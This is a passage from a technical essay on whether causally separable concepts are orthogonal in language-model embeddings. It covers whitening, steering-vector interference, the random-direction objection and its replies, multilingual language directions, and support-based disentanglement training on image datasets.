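Zero correlation is also weaker than independence, even over the word list. The two are equivalent when both projections take only two values, as in the table of four nouns. But real vocabularies contain many words that have neither a gender nor a job, so zero correlation no longer guarantees independence.

If we add four words with zero projection on both concepts, such as "sous" ("under"), to the French list, the correlation is still zero. But every word with a nonzero gender projection now also has a nonzero job projection, so one projection gives information about the other.

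*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measures this kind of dependence by squaring two coordinates of each whitened word vector, multiplying the squares and averaging the products over the vocabulary. The average is 1 if the coordinates are independent, but an average of 1 doesn't prove independence. For the eight French words, the average is 2.

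They applied the measure to 300-dimensional embeddings from word2vec's skip-gram method, which gives each word one fixed vector. Before measuring, they rotated the whitened coordinates with independent component analysis, which looks for the rotation that makes them as independent as possible. The coordinates were uncorrelated by construction, yet many pairs were clearly dependent. The measure was 1.93 between a coordinate on which "dishes" and "sauce" scored highly and one for "beer" and "ale". It was 2.32 between coordinates for "dna" and "acid", largely because words such as "ribose" score highly on both. Between the food coordinate and one for "statesman" and "astronomer", it was 0.99.

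More dependent coordinates tend to be closer in meaning. The team asked the language model GPT-4o mini whether a coordinate's top words were more closely related to those of its most dependent partner or those of a partner with low dependence. It chose the most dependent partner in 69% of comparisons and the other in 27%. These coordinates are not concepts defined by counterfactual pairs, and the embeddings are much simpler than a language model. Still, the result shows that topical association, like that between nursing and women, can remain after whitening, and that a statistic slightly better than correlation can detect it.

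The theorem needs only zero correlation, but the gap matters to anyone who reads a right angle as proof of statistical independence.

### An unbalanced word list

So far the vocabulary has contained every combination equally often. Suppose instead that it contains five nouns for mechanical jobs, four masculine and one feminine, and five for caring jobs, one masculine and four feminine. For simplicity, all words of the same kind share the vector given above, and "job" now means mechanical or caring work.

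Real vocabularies could easily be lopsided in this way. Tokenizers tend to keep common strings whole and split rare ones. LLaMA-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "princess". If text uses masculine forms more often for mechanical jobs and feminine forms more often for caring jobs, the word list can end up with the same imbalance.

Gender and job are still causally separable, since all four combinations exist. The vectors and the true embedding directions, (1, −1) and (0, 1), have not changed. But the projections onto those directions now have a correlation of 0.6 over the list, so Assumption 3.3 is false.

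The covariance matrix has rows (3.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 1), and the formula gives the two directions a cosine of −0.6. The cosine is negative even though gender and job are positively correlated in the list, because inverting a covariance matrix, like running a regression with several predictors, subtracts from each concept what the other predicts. The estimated embedding direction for gender is proportional to (1, −1.6), and projecting a word onto it gives the word's gender code minus 0.6 times its job code. Similarly, projecting onto the job direction gives the job code minus 0.6 times the gender code. The correlation between these two projections is −0.6, as the identity implies.

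Steering with the estimated direction gives the wrong result because it changes occupation as well as gender. Suppose a researcher wants to turn "infirmier" into "infirmière" and chooses a push that raises the score of "infirmière" by 5 relative to "infirmier". The same push raises "mécanicien" by 3 and "mécanicienne" by 8, also relative to "infirmier". With gender held fixed, the log-odds of caring against mechanical work fall by 3, so a strong enough push makes "mécanicienne" the most likely of the four words.

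This is entanglement along the estimated direction under the definition used here. The entanglement comes entirely from the estimate, because the same model has a direction, (1, −1), that changes only gender.

A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily help. If we add 90 words that have a gender but no job, half of them masculine, along with any number of words that have neither, the correlation of the true projections falls to 6/√(100 · 10) = 0.19. The cosine becomes −0.19, which would look nearly orthogonal in a heatmap. But the side effect of steering gender, relative to the intended effect, is still minus the covariance of the two codes divided by the variance of the job code, or −6/10. Steering job changes gender by only −6/100 of the intended effect. The cosine averages over these two unequal effects, so a small cosine does not guarantee a small side effect when one concept appears in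 far more words than the other.

A pair's cosine can also be zero when Assumption 3.3 fails for that pair. Suppose that in a three-dimensional model, gender and job each have a correlation of 0.6 over the word list with a third separable concept, such as indoor against outdoor work, and a correlation of 0.36 with each other. Because 0.36 = 0.6 × 0.6, the third concept fully accounts for the correlation between gender and job. After whitening, gender and job are exactly orthogonal even though their true projections are correlated, and a plot like the one in Park and colleagues' appendix would show zero correlation. The estimated gender direction still moves the third concept, with which it has a cosine of −0.51.

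In general, a cosine under the formula reflects the negative of the correlation between two concepts' true projections after controlling for the other concepts in the basis. If a complete basis of directions were mutually orthogonal, the true projections would be uncorrelated, because the inverse of a diagonal matrix is diagonal. The 27 directions that Park and colleagues tested are far from a complete basis, so an unmeasured third concept could still make the projections of two orthogonal concepts correlate.

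### Weighting words by their frequency

Yokoi and colleagues propose a different covariance matrix. They argue that each vector in a vocabulary stands for a type, such as the word "the", but averages over language should count tokens, the separate occurrences of that word. Their method, Zipfian whitening, therefore weights every word by its frequency when computing the mean and the covariance.

On a standard test of whether sentence vectors agree with human judgments of similarity, the difference was large:

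| Embeddings | Unprocessed | Uniform whitening | Zipfian whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| Word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |

Across many sets of embeddings, performance on the test also had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a frequency-weighted measure of how evenly the vectors spread in all directions, and of −0.21 with the unweighted version.

Using word frequencies in the causal inner product would build statistical independence into the geometry, and separable concepts that are correlated in the corpus would lose their orthogonality. In the French example, weighting the four nouns by 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 gives the same covariance matrix as listing 4, 1, 1 and 4 words, and so the same cosine of −0.6 and the same faulty steering direction. The identity between cosines and correlations still holds, but the correlations are now those in text, so a right angle would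 mean that the estimated projections are uncorrelated there.

Success on sentence similarity isn't evidence against this, because the benchmark rewards emphasis on rare, informative words and doesn't test whether one concept can change without another. The embeddings in the table also come from older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Yokoi and colleagues place language models trained with the ordinary softmax loss in the family that corresponds to uniform weights.

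Researchers can weight words by frequency without noticing. Yokoi and colleagues point out that running a corpus through a model produces one vector for every occurrence of a word, so common words count more when those vectors are whitened. They compared this with a version that cancels the frequencies. On the same similarity test, whitening BERT's vectors gave a score of 64.9 with the frequency weights and 60.5 without them. A researcher who wants separable concepts to be orthogonal has to worry about correlations in the corpus used to produce such vectors.

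Uniform weights are safe only if the vocabulary is balanced. In the ten-word example, weights that give the four kinds of word equal total weight would recover the correct directions. But choosing those weights requires knowing every word's gender and job, so the formula would lose its main convenience. Weights that balance gender and job may also unbalance another pair of concepts.

### Non-orthogonal directions need not be entangled

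Many accounts of steering treat orthogonality and independent control as the same thing. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, states that feature directions that are not orthogonal are entangled, and that two features can change independently only if their inner product is zero. He illustrates this with gender and professional position, drawn first as two slanted arrows and then as two perpendicular ones.

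The claim is partly right. Braun measures a feature by projecting a representation onto the feature's direction, and changes the feature by moving the representation along that direction. If the same vector is used for both, moving a distance t along the first feature's direction changes the second feature's measured value by t times the inner product of the two directions. But "only if" is too strong even in this case. As long as the two directions are not parallel, moving along the part of the first that is perpendicular to the second changes the first feature without changing the second.

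In general, the vector used to read a concept and the vector used to change it are different objects. For the last layer, the unembedding direction γ̄ is used for reading and the embedding direction λ̄ for steering. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that programs store both as lists of d numbers, but the two transform differently under a change of coordinates, and identifying one with the other requires further structure, such as an inner product. In later work on the geometry of the softmax, Park and colleagues call adding a probe's weights to a representation a "type mismatch".

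The quantity that decides whether steering W disturbs Z is therefore

λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z,

the product of one concept's steering direction with the other's reading direction. In the French example, this product is zero both for steering gender and for steering job, so each concept can change without the other, although the reading directions are 45° apart and the steering directions 135° apart. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies similar reasoning to steering inside the network. To the extent that the model's readout is linear, the effect of a steering vector depends on its projection through the unembedding matrix.

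A badly chosen steering vector can cause interference in the same model. A common method subtracts the average context embedding before masculine words from the average before feminine words. With the hospital and garage contexts, this gives a multiple of (1, 0), because feminine words mostly follow hospital scenes. Its dot product with the job direction (1, 1) is as large as its dot product with the gender direction, so it moves both concepts equally. The steering vector reflects the correlation in the data, even though the model's word vectors allow one that changes gender without changing job.

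A nonzero cosine does imply a side effect in one case, when the steering direction comes from the whitening formula. Then λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z equals the inner product ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩, so if the inner product is nonzero, steering with this vector will move Z. As the unbalanced word list showed, other steering vectors might not move Z.

### How far reading and steering directions can differ

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove how loosely steering and reading directions can be connected. They study a model layer that stores each feature by adding a multiple of its representation vector a, the steering direction, and reads it by taking a dot product with its probe vector b, the reading direction. Accurate reading requires aᵢᵀbᵢ to be close to 1 for each feature, and aᵢᵀbⱼ to be close to 0 for every two different features. It sets no condition on the angle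 between two representation vectors, or between two probe vectors.

Their Proposition 9 gives an extreme case in which every feature can still be read accurately. With enough dimensions and only a few features active in each input, all representation vectors can point in almost the same direction, and so can all probe vectors, while each feature's representation vector is almost perpendicular to its probe vector.

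The construction is simple. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂, … and two more, a* and b*, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + s a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + s b*.

With s = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of about 0.1. The large shared parts add little to aᵢᵀbⱼ, because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ. So aᵢᵀbⱼ is roughly cᵢᵀcⱼ, which is close to 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise.

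Each vector in this example is about 3.2 units long. Proposition 11 shows that a small cosine between a feature's representation and probe vectors requires long vectors: if no vector is longer than g, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/g², where ε is the permitted reading error. As g approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, a feature's two vectors come to coincide and the vectors of different features become perpendicular, so Braun's picture is right under those conditions.

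Whether a real model comes close to those conditions depends partly on the choice of coordinates, because a linear map can shorten the probe vectors and lengthen the representation vectors without changing their products. Garg and colleagues apply the distinction between these two kinds of vectors to sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into features. Sparse autoencoders have separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back. On this analysis, a feature has a direction in each set of weights, although people have argued about which set contains its true direction.

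But using separate directions for reading and steering cannot remove every conflict, because a model may have more separable concepts than dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three concepts, each a change of sign along one axis of a three-dimensional space. The three can vary freely, but if a model represents them in two dimensions, no inner product makes their directions all orthogonal to each other.

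The problem can be stated in terms of orthogonality, but it also arises in reading and steering concepts. For n concepts not to interfere with each other, the matrix of all products λ̄ᵢᵀγ̄ⱼ must be zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Such a matrix has rank n, but a matrix of products of d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d. So with more than d concepts, at least one steering direction must disturb another concept, whatever inner product the researcher chooses.

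The disturbance can be small. By the bound Garg and colleagues use, 100,000 directions fit into 4,096 dimensions with every pairwise cosine below about 0.11 in absolute value. But the errors add up when many features are active together. If at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to keep the total reading error below a fixed limit. Garg and colleagues prove that no linear method can do much better.

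## Measurements of concept directions in language models' output vocabularies

Park and colleagues tried the whitening formula on the smallest LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts and 641 counterfactual pairs. Most of the pairs came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of related words for testing word vectors, and most of the others came from ChatGPT. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which left some concepts with very few pairs.

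| Concept | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | 63 |
| English⇒French | April, avril | 46 |
| lower⇒upper (capitalization) | always, Always | 34 |
| frequent⇒infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| thing⇒part | bus, seats | 13 |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 |
| pronoun⇒possessive | he, his | 4 |

The study's 27 concepts include gender but not occupation, so it did not measure the angle between the directions for those two concepts. "Actor" and "actress" differ in gender but name the same occupation. The study's results apply to gender and occupation only by analogy with the concepts it includes.

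### Whether the pairs share a direction

For each concept, Park and colleagues averaged the differences between the word vectors of its pairs and scaled the average to length 1 under the formula. To check whether these differences point the same way, they left out each pair in turn, recomputed the concept's direction from the other pairs, and projected the omitted pair's difference onto it. For comparison, they projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs onto the concept's direction.

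Leaving the tested pair out of the average matters a great deal in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Difference vectors from unrelated word pairs are nearly perpendicular in such a space, and each of n perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 1/√n with their average. That cosine is 0.5 for four pairs and 0.3 for eleven, so if the tested pair were included, four random word pairs would seem to share a direction.

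For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs were clearly more aligned than the random pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, possibly because its pairs hardly define a single change. A bus, for example, has many parts, and "seats" is an arbitrary choice among them.

This alignment is a fairly modest requirement because the differences only have to point in roughly the same direction. Solving analogies is harder. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that GloVe word vectors scored 75% on earlier analogy tests but less than 30% on BATS.

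### The heatmap

The 27 concepts form 351 pairs, and Park and colleagues plotted the absolute inner product of each pair as a color. Most values are near zero. The larger values form two obvious blocks, one for the ten verb concepts and one for the four language concepts, with some scattered elsewhere.

Some of the block structure follows arithmetically from how the concepts are defined. Six of the verb concepts are the six possible changes among four forms of a verb, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". If the lists contained the same verbs, all six directions would lie in a three-dimensional space, where at most three can be mutually orthogonal. Likewise, the three changes among French, German and Spanish would lie in a plane.

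The language block would look much the same if the word vectors were random. Suppose the average vectors for English, French, German and Spanish (e, f, g and s) are perpendicular and equally long. English⇒French is then f − e and French⇒German is g − f, and their cosine is −0.5 because f occurs in both with opposite signs. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish share no language, so their cosine is 0. Park and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA-2, where English⇒French overlaps strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but is nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish.

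That last zero in the heatmap does not establish that the two concepts are causally separable. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish are not, because no word is both French and Spanish (apart from coincidences of spelling). Their directions are still nearly orthogonal, which a causal inner product allows.

The lower⇒upper direction, which represents capitalization, has a noticeable inner product with every language concept except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues attribute this to spelling conventions, since German capitalizes all nouns and English only proper nouns, while French and Spanish follow similar rules. Capitalization and language are separable because a model can output "ami", "Ami", "Freund" or "freund", but spelling conventions make them correlated. In this respect, they resemble gender and occupation more than most other pairs in the heatmap do.

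Even so, this overlap may be weak evidence of how the model represents the two concepts. Park and colleagues' example pairs for the language concepts are "April" and "avril", "ami" and "Freund", "Arbeit" and "trabajo", and "année" and "año". The first three change the capitalization as well as the language. Averaging such pairs puts some capitalization into the language direction, regardless of how the model represents the two concepts. Using only pairs with matching capitalization would be a better test.

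### Euclidean angles in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues were surprised to find that ordinary Euclidean angles also work fairly well in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts have nearly orthogonal directions even without whitening. They suspect that initialization or training keeps the spread of the word vectors about equal in every direction, in which case whitening changes little. Whitening does help with some pairs of concepts. For example, the frequent⇒infrequent direction has high Euclidean inner products with many concepts from which it is separable, and whitening makes these much smaller.

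The result is different for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, where Euclidean angles do not reflect meaning but whitened angles still do. Park and colleagues mention that Gemma uses the same vectors to read words and to predict them, which may make the origin of the space meaningful. But shifting the origin does not change the difference between any two word vectors, so the explanation would have to involve the shape of the cloud of word vectors.

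The Gemma comparison is a good reason not to trust Euclidean cosines, but it is weaker evidence that whitening reveals separability. If word vectors were normally distributed and a single axis carried half of their variance, the differences of random word pairs would have Euclidean cosines of around 0.3 in absolute value. Whitening would equalize the variance across axes and bring these cosines close to zero. So whitening such vectors makes arbitrary directions nearly orthogonal, not only those of separable concepts.

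### The random-direction objection

Golechha and Nandi (2024) based an objection on this point in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues developed it in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. The cosine between two random directions in a d-dimensional space averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for LLaMA-2 (d = 4,096) and 0.022 for Gemma-2B (d = 2,048). They argue that whitening therefore makes almost any two concepts almost orthogonal, whether or not they are separable.

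Among 351 random pairs of directions, typically none would have a cosine much above 0.05, so nearly all of them would look like zero on the heatmap's color scale, which runs up to 1. Park and colleagues compared their heatmap with a Euclidean one, but not with one made from random word pairs.

Small cosines are even harder to interpret because the estimated directions are noisy, and concepts that overlap can look orthogonal when each has only a few pairs. As an invented example, suppose that the part of each pair's difference along the true concept direction is a third as long as the rest, and that the rest is unrelated from pair to pair. If two concepts have a true cosine of 0.2, the estimated cosine will be about 0.11 with eleven pairs per concept and about 0.06 with four, which is hardly more than the largest value expected by chance.

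Near-zero values are evidence against a strong overlap when the directions are well estimated, but this is only useful for a pair that someone had reason to expect to overlap. Few people would expect gender to overlap with the plural or the past tense. Gender and occupation would have been a harder test of the separability criterion, because their directions should clearly overlap if the geometry is based on statistical association and should not overlap if it is based on separability.

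### Joy, sadness and nonsense

The objectors' own experiments concerned categories, such as "animal" and "mammal", rather than word pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) had extended the theory to these categories. Each category has a vector whose dot product with a word's vector is the same for every word in the category and zero for every other word. Adding the animal vector to a context should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of mammal words relative to other animal words. In the whitened space, the animal vector should therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors.

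Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on new word lists. One set covered emotions, with words such as "mirth" and "bliss" for joy and "dejection" and "anguish" for sadness. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal in their plot, although the researchers had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Another set had five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated words each. These showed the same right angles as the animal categories, and the same triangles and tetrahedra that the theory predicts for categories such as mammal, bird and fish. The researchers also replaced Gemma's word vectors with a random, untrained matrix and got the same geometry again.

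A small calculation shows why nonsense categories can pass the test. Let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1, each representing a word. Let the parent category's vector be their average, (a + b + c)/3, and the child's be a. The parent's dot products with the child and with itself are both 1/3, so the parent is exactly perpendicular to the child minus the parent. This holds for any three words, as long as the parent's list contains the child's and the vectors are perpendicular. Vectors in a high-dimensional whitened space are nearly perpendicular.

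One reader of the original post repeated the nonsense test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The same shapes appeared, but the random categories were closer to the center than the animal ones. That makes sense if the members of a real category share something that averaging doesn't cancel out. It also suggests that the length of a category's vector is more informative than its angles.

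### The reply

Kiho Park, first author on both papers, answered that the emotions plot showed joy words in a plane defined by sadness and emotions in general, and contained no estimate of the joy vector. When he estimated both vectors from the objectors' lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22.

This is about ten times the chance spread for Gemma-2B, so joy and sadness are not orthogonal in the way that random directions are. Nor do they point in opposite directions. A modest positive cosine is what the hierarchical theory predicts for two kinds of emotion, since both vectors should contain the emotion vector. (One caveat is that any words on both lists would raise the cosine automatically. The lists for anger and disgust, for example, share "displeasure" and "disdain".)

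Park and his coauthors also rejected the expectation behind the test. Golechha and Nandi report an email reply in which Park and his coauthors said that joy and sadness are causally separable and that some contexts should make both words more likely. For example, the opening "She was overcome with" favors both "joy" and "sadness" over "carpentry". Their objection seems right. Words with opposite meanings often fit the same contexts, so there is no reason for their vectors to be opposed.

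Such a geometry should still allow steering both ways, although the objectors argued that it makes this impossible. Subtracting the sadness vector will not produce joy, but in the theory the direction from sadness to joy is the joy vector minus the sadness vector. Adding this difference should raise the odds of joy words relative to sadness words, and subtracting it should lower them.

### Better controls for hierarchies

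Park agreed that the first version of the hierarchy paper did not have enough baselines. For the revised version, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They added three controls to their test of whether parent vectors are perpendicular to child-minus-parent vectors in Gemma-2B.

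The first control replaced each parent with a random category. The cosine moved far from zero, and the researchers took this as a sign that high dimensionality alone does not explain the right angles. But the cosine would almost certainly have moved away from zero whether or not that is true. If child c and random parent r are perpendicular, the dot product of c − r with r is −|r|², and the cosine is −0.71 when c and r have equal length.

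Shuffling the word vectors among the words was a better test. It destroys meaning but keeps the word lists nested. The right angles remained, as the calculation with a, b and c predicts. On its own, this result supports the objectors.

In the third control, Park and colleagues removed the nesting by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words, so that some of the child's words were no longer in the parent's sample. The cosines fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

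A rough calculation with averages gives a similar figure for the shuffled case, an expected cosine of about −0.24 if the vectors are perpendicular and the child contains half of the parent's words. The real vectors do not show this negative cosine because words in a real category resemble one another, so different samples give nearly the same category vector. The control therefore supports the claim that hierarchical right angles reflect something about meaning.

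Other comparisons with shuffled vectors support the same conclusion. Words held out from the estimation had projections close to the predicted value with real vectors and close to zero with shuffled ones. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had similar vectors only when the word vectors were real. The sibling comparison is the most persuasive because the test could easily have failed, and neither nesting nor high dimensionality would make sibling vectors similar.

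None of these controls applies directly to binary concepts. A direction such as male⇒female comes from differences between paired words, not from nested lists, so the nesting problem doesn't arise. The argument from high dimensionality does apply to binary concepts, but only to the near-zero entries of the heatmap. It doesn't affect the alignment of counterfactual pairs, because that test already had a baseline of random word pairs, or the steering results for "king" and "queen".

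So a right angle alone is weak evidence, while an inner product reliably different from zero can be informative if neither shared words nor the algebra of the directions forces it. Its source may still be statistical. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry of hierarchies to how often words occur together. It compares theoretical inner products for small WordNet trees of fifteen categories with those of word2vec and Gemma vectors. One control shuffles vectors only within each tree to test whether the arrangement of the categories matters, and not just the set of vectors. If co-occurrence explains these angles, the most informative parts of the geometry reflect statistical dependence in text.

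### Related languages

The multilingual study by Marinov and colleagues tried to apply this lesson. It covered four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which give 28 bilingual contrasts such as English⇒French. The team also included three concepts unrelated to language. They estimated the directions from translated word pairs and used the whitening formula in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

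Most contrasts that shared no language were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues concede that this can happen in any high-dimensional space after whitening, so they focus on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. They consider this pattern more consistent with linguistic similarity than with noise. Related languages also had less distinct directions. For example, word pairs aligned clearly for English and French but only weakly for Dutch and Swedish.

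The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs, of which 168 share a language. For the reasons given above, many of these 168 should overlap whether or not the languages are related, so the effect of relatedness is easier to assess in the other 210. If all Romance languages shared one vector component and all Germanic languages shared another, English⇒French and German⇒Spanish would overlap because both go from Germanic to Romance. English⇒German and French⇒Spanish would not, because the family component cancels within each contrast.

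Shared spelling could also produce such a pattern. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and a model has one vector for that token. English⇒Spanish and German⇒Italian would overlap if both lists contained "casa", even if all the vectors were random. Shuffling the vectors among the tokens while keeping the lists fixed would show how much overlap comes from shared tokens, but Marinov and colleagues did not report such a control for their heatmaps. They acknowledge that surface features may account for some of the overlap, and they found the same association between German and capitalization as in LLaMA-2. They also saw larger values for languages that the models represent poorly, so relatedness may not be the only reason that values differ from zero.

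The Italian⇒Portuguese direction also partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, although neither language was used to compute it. The male⇒female direction left the two sets largely overlapping. The separation is therefore unlikely to be purely random, though shared spelling might again contribute.

The study also found that the languages in a family form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the family's direction. This result is less impressive because nonsense categories formed similar shapes.

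The multilingual study provides moderate evidence that the departures from orthogonality carry information about languages. No two of its contrasts are causally separable, as with English⇒French and German⇒Spanish in LLaMA-2.

### The survey's assessment

In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues side largely with the objectors. They write that the near-orthogonality of random concepts "later weakened" the empirical claim that causally separable concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product. They also dismiss the random-parent control in the hierarchy paper as largely trivial. Both judgments are fair, but the survey omits the strongest part of the reply, the control that combined shuffled vectors with separate 70% samples.

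Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the location within it, the concept and the data. They also want researchers to state whether they mean that a representation contains a concept or that the model uses it. The heatmap meets the first requirement reasonably well because it covers 27 concepts in the output vectors of one LLaMA-2 model, with every word weighted equally. It cannot distinguish between containing a concept and using it, because the calculation involves no contexts.

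The survey leaves open why some concepts have linear representations and others do not. One candidate explanation is how often related words occur together in the training data. The survey cites work by Merullo and colleagues in which linear relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals, tended to appear when the related words often occurred together and failed to appear when they seldom did. According to Lee and colleagues, it is still unknown whether co-occurrence causes the linear structure or merely accompanies it.

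## Training experiments with correlated factors

Studying a finished language model is a poor way to find out whether co-occurrence causes geometric structure, because nobody controlled the correlations in its training text. In smaller experiments, researchers can set the correlations or count them exactly before training a network. They also know the true factors, so they can check whether the network has separated them. Much of this work uses images, where the factors are properties such as an object's shape, size and color.

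### Support and positivity

The support of a distribution is the set of combinations with positive probability. Gender and occupation are strongly correlated among the nurses and surgeons in the online biographies, but the support still contains all four combinations.

Theorem 9 in Wang and Jordan's *Desiderata for Representation Learning* assumes that a hidden common cause C influences several factors and that the factors do not influence one another. It also assumes positivity, which means that each factor can take any of its values whatever the value of C. Under these assumptions, the factors' joint support is a full grid, containing every combination of their individual values.

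The argument is short. Once C is fixed, the factors are independent, so for two factors

P(z₁, z₂) = Σ P(c) · P(z₁ | c) · P(z₂ | c), where the sum runs over all values c of the common cause.

Positivity makes every term greater than zero, so the sum is too.

Suppose that half of all hospital texts describe wards and half describe operating theaters, and that everyone in them is either a nurse or a surgeon. On the wards, 90% of people are women and 90% are nurses. In the theaters, both figures are 10%. Within each setting, gender and occupation are independent. Overall, 41% of people are female nurses, 41% are male surgeons, and the other two combinations have 9% each. The correlation between gender and occupation is 0.64, and all four combinations occur.

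Now suppose that no text about a theater mentions a woman and no text about a ward mentions a surgeon. Positivity fails, and female surgeons disappear from the corpus, although neither concept affects the other and anyone can still write "female surgeon". (Positivity is stricter than necessary. If only the theaters excluded women, female surgeons would still turn up on the wards.)

In Wang and Jordan's sample from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, mustaches and goatees occur only on men, which they describe as a violation of positivity. A direct causal link would explain the pattern equally well, since male hormones make beards grow, and the photographs alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, a photograph of a woman wearing a false mustache would supply the missing combination.

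The theorem holds in only one direction, because one factor can influence another without ruling out any of its values. A missing combination doesn't prove that two factors are causally inseparable either. Wang and Jordan treat "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" as entangled because rabbits cannot swim. The two still pass the four-outputs test for causal separability, because a person can edit a rabbit into a picture of the sea.

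### Finding factors by their support

Support can help a network find the true factors because mixing them usually makes the possible values of one coordinate depend on the others. Wang and Jordan illustrate this with one factor that ranges from 1 to 2 and another that ranges from 0 to 2. The possible pairs fill a rectangle, though some pairs may be more likely than others. If a representation stores the factors' sum and difference instead, a sum of 4 is possible only when both factors are 2, so the difference must be 0. A sum of 1 forces a difference of 1. The mixture can therefore be detected even if the original factors are strongly correlated.

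Their Theorem 11 generalizes the example, but it needs several further conditions. Other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version. The theorem also assumes that the factors vary over an interval. If two binary concepts, W and Z, occur in all four combinations, then so do the coordinates "W" and "W equals Z". The support therefore doesn't determine which pair of coordinates is the natural one. This limitation matters for concepts such as male⇒female, which are binary.

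Wang and Jordan tested a support-based score on four image collections, sampled so that the true factors had correlations above 0.8. They scrambled the factors with random polynomials and counted how often the score rated the true factors as less entangled than the scrambled ones. They compared the score with total correlation, which measures how far a set of variables is from statistical independence.

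| Image collection | Support score correct | Total correlation correct |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.8% | 85.8% |
| SmallNORB | 96.8% | 7.0% |
| dSprites | 98.0% | 16.2% |
| Cars3D | 89.2% | 9.0% |

On three of the datasets, total correlation did far worse than chance, presumably because it penalized the true factors for being correlated. The task was fairly easy for the support score, since polynomial scrambling bends the edges of the grid. Another measure of dependence, based on the Wasserstein distance, did better than the support score on Cars3D, with 96.4%, but scored only 47.8% on SmallNORB and 31.0% on dSprites.

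### Training for support instead of independence

In 2022, Roth and colleagues turned the same idea into a training method and tested it on a much larger scale, with more than 20,000 models. They compared it with variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image. A penalty pushes these numbers toward a standard distribution in which they are independent. The β-VAE strengthens this penalty, while the β-TCVAE and FactorVAE penalize total correlation.

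The new method penalizes gaps in the support. For a batch of 64 images and any two coordinates of the representation, it works as follows:

1. Combine each of the 64 observed values of one coordinate with each of the 64 values of the other, which gives 4,096 points.
2. Find the distance from each point to the nearest representation of a real image in the batch.
3. Take the largest of these distances as the penalty for the two coordinates.

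Training reduces the sum of these penalties over many pairs of coordinates. It also minimizes the reconstruction error, because otherwise the network could remove every gap by giving all images the same representation. Roth and colleagues consider coordinates two at a time because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors.

They used three image collections, Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, and imposed correlations by sampling images with probability proportional to

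exp(−(z₁ − z₂)² / 2σ²),

where z₁ and z₂ are two factors scaled to the same range. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. Most of the tests used σ = 0.1, which for two continuous factors between 0 and 1 gives a correlation of about 0.94. In the hardest setting, one factor was correlated with all the others, with σ = 0.2.

To score a model, they trained classifiers to predict the true factors from its coordinates. The score, called DCI disentanglement, is 100 if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. They computed it on images with uncorrelated factors, so that a coordinate that helps to predict both object size and object type must mix the two. If size and type were correlated, a coordinate for size alone would also help to predict type.

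The median scores on Shapes3D were as follows, where "support" stands for the new penalty:

| Correlated factors in training | β-VAE | Support alone | β-VAE + support | β-TCVAE | β-TCVAE + support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 68.3 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 51.6 |
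| One factor with all others | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 61.5 |

Adding the support penalty improved both methods in every row, by as much as 67% for the β-VAE in the last row. The other two collections showed the same pattern with lower scores. On MPI3D, tuning removed the independence penalties and left only the support penalty. Training with that penalty alone gave a score of 32.8 without correlations, compared with 25.6 for the β-VAE. On dSprites, the β-VAE with the support penalty scored 49.9 without correlations and between 19.7 and 37.5 with one correlated pair of factors, depending on the pair.

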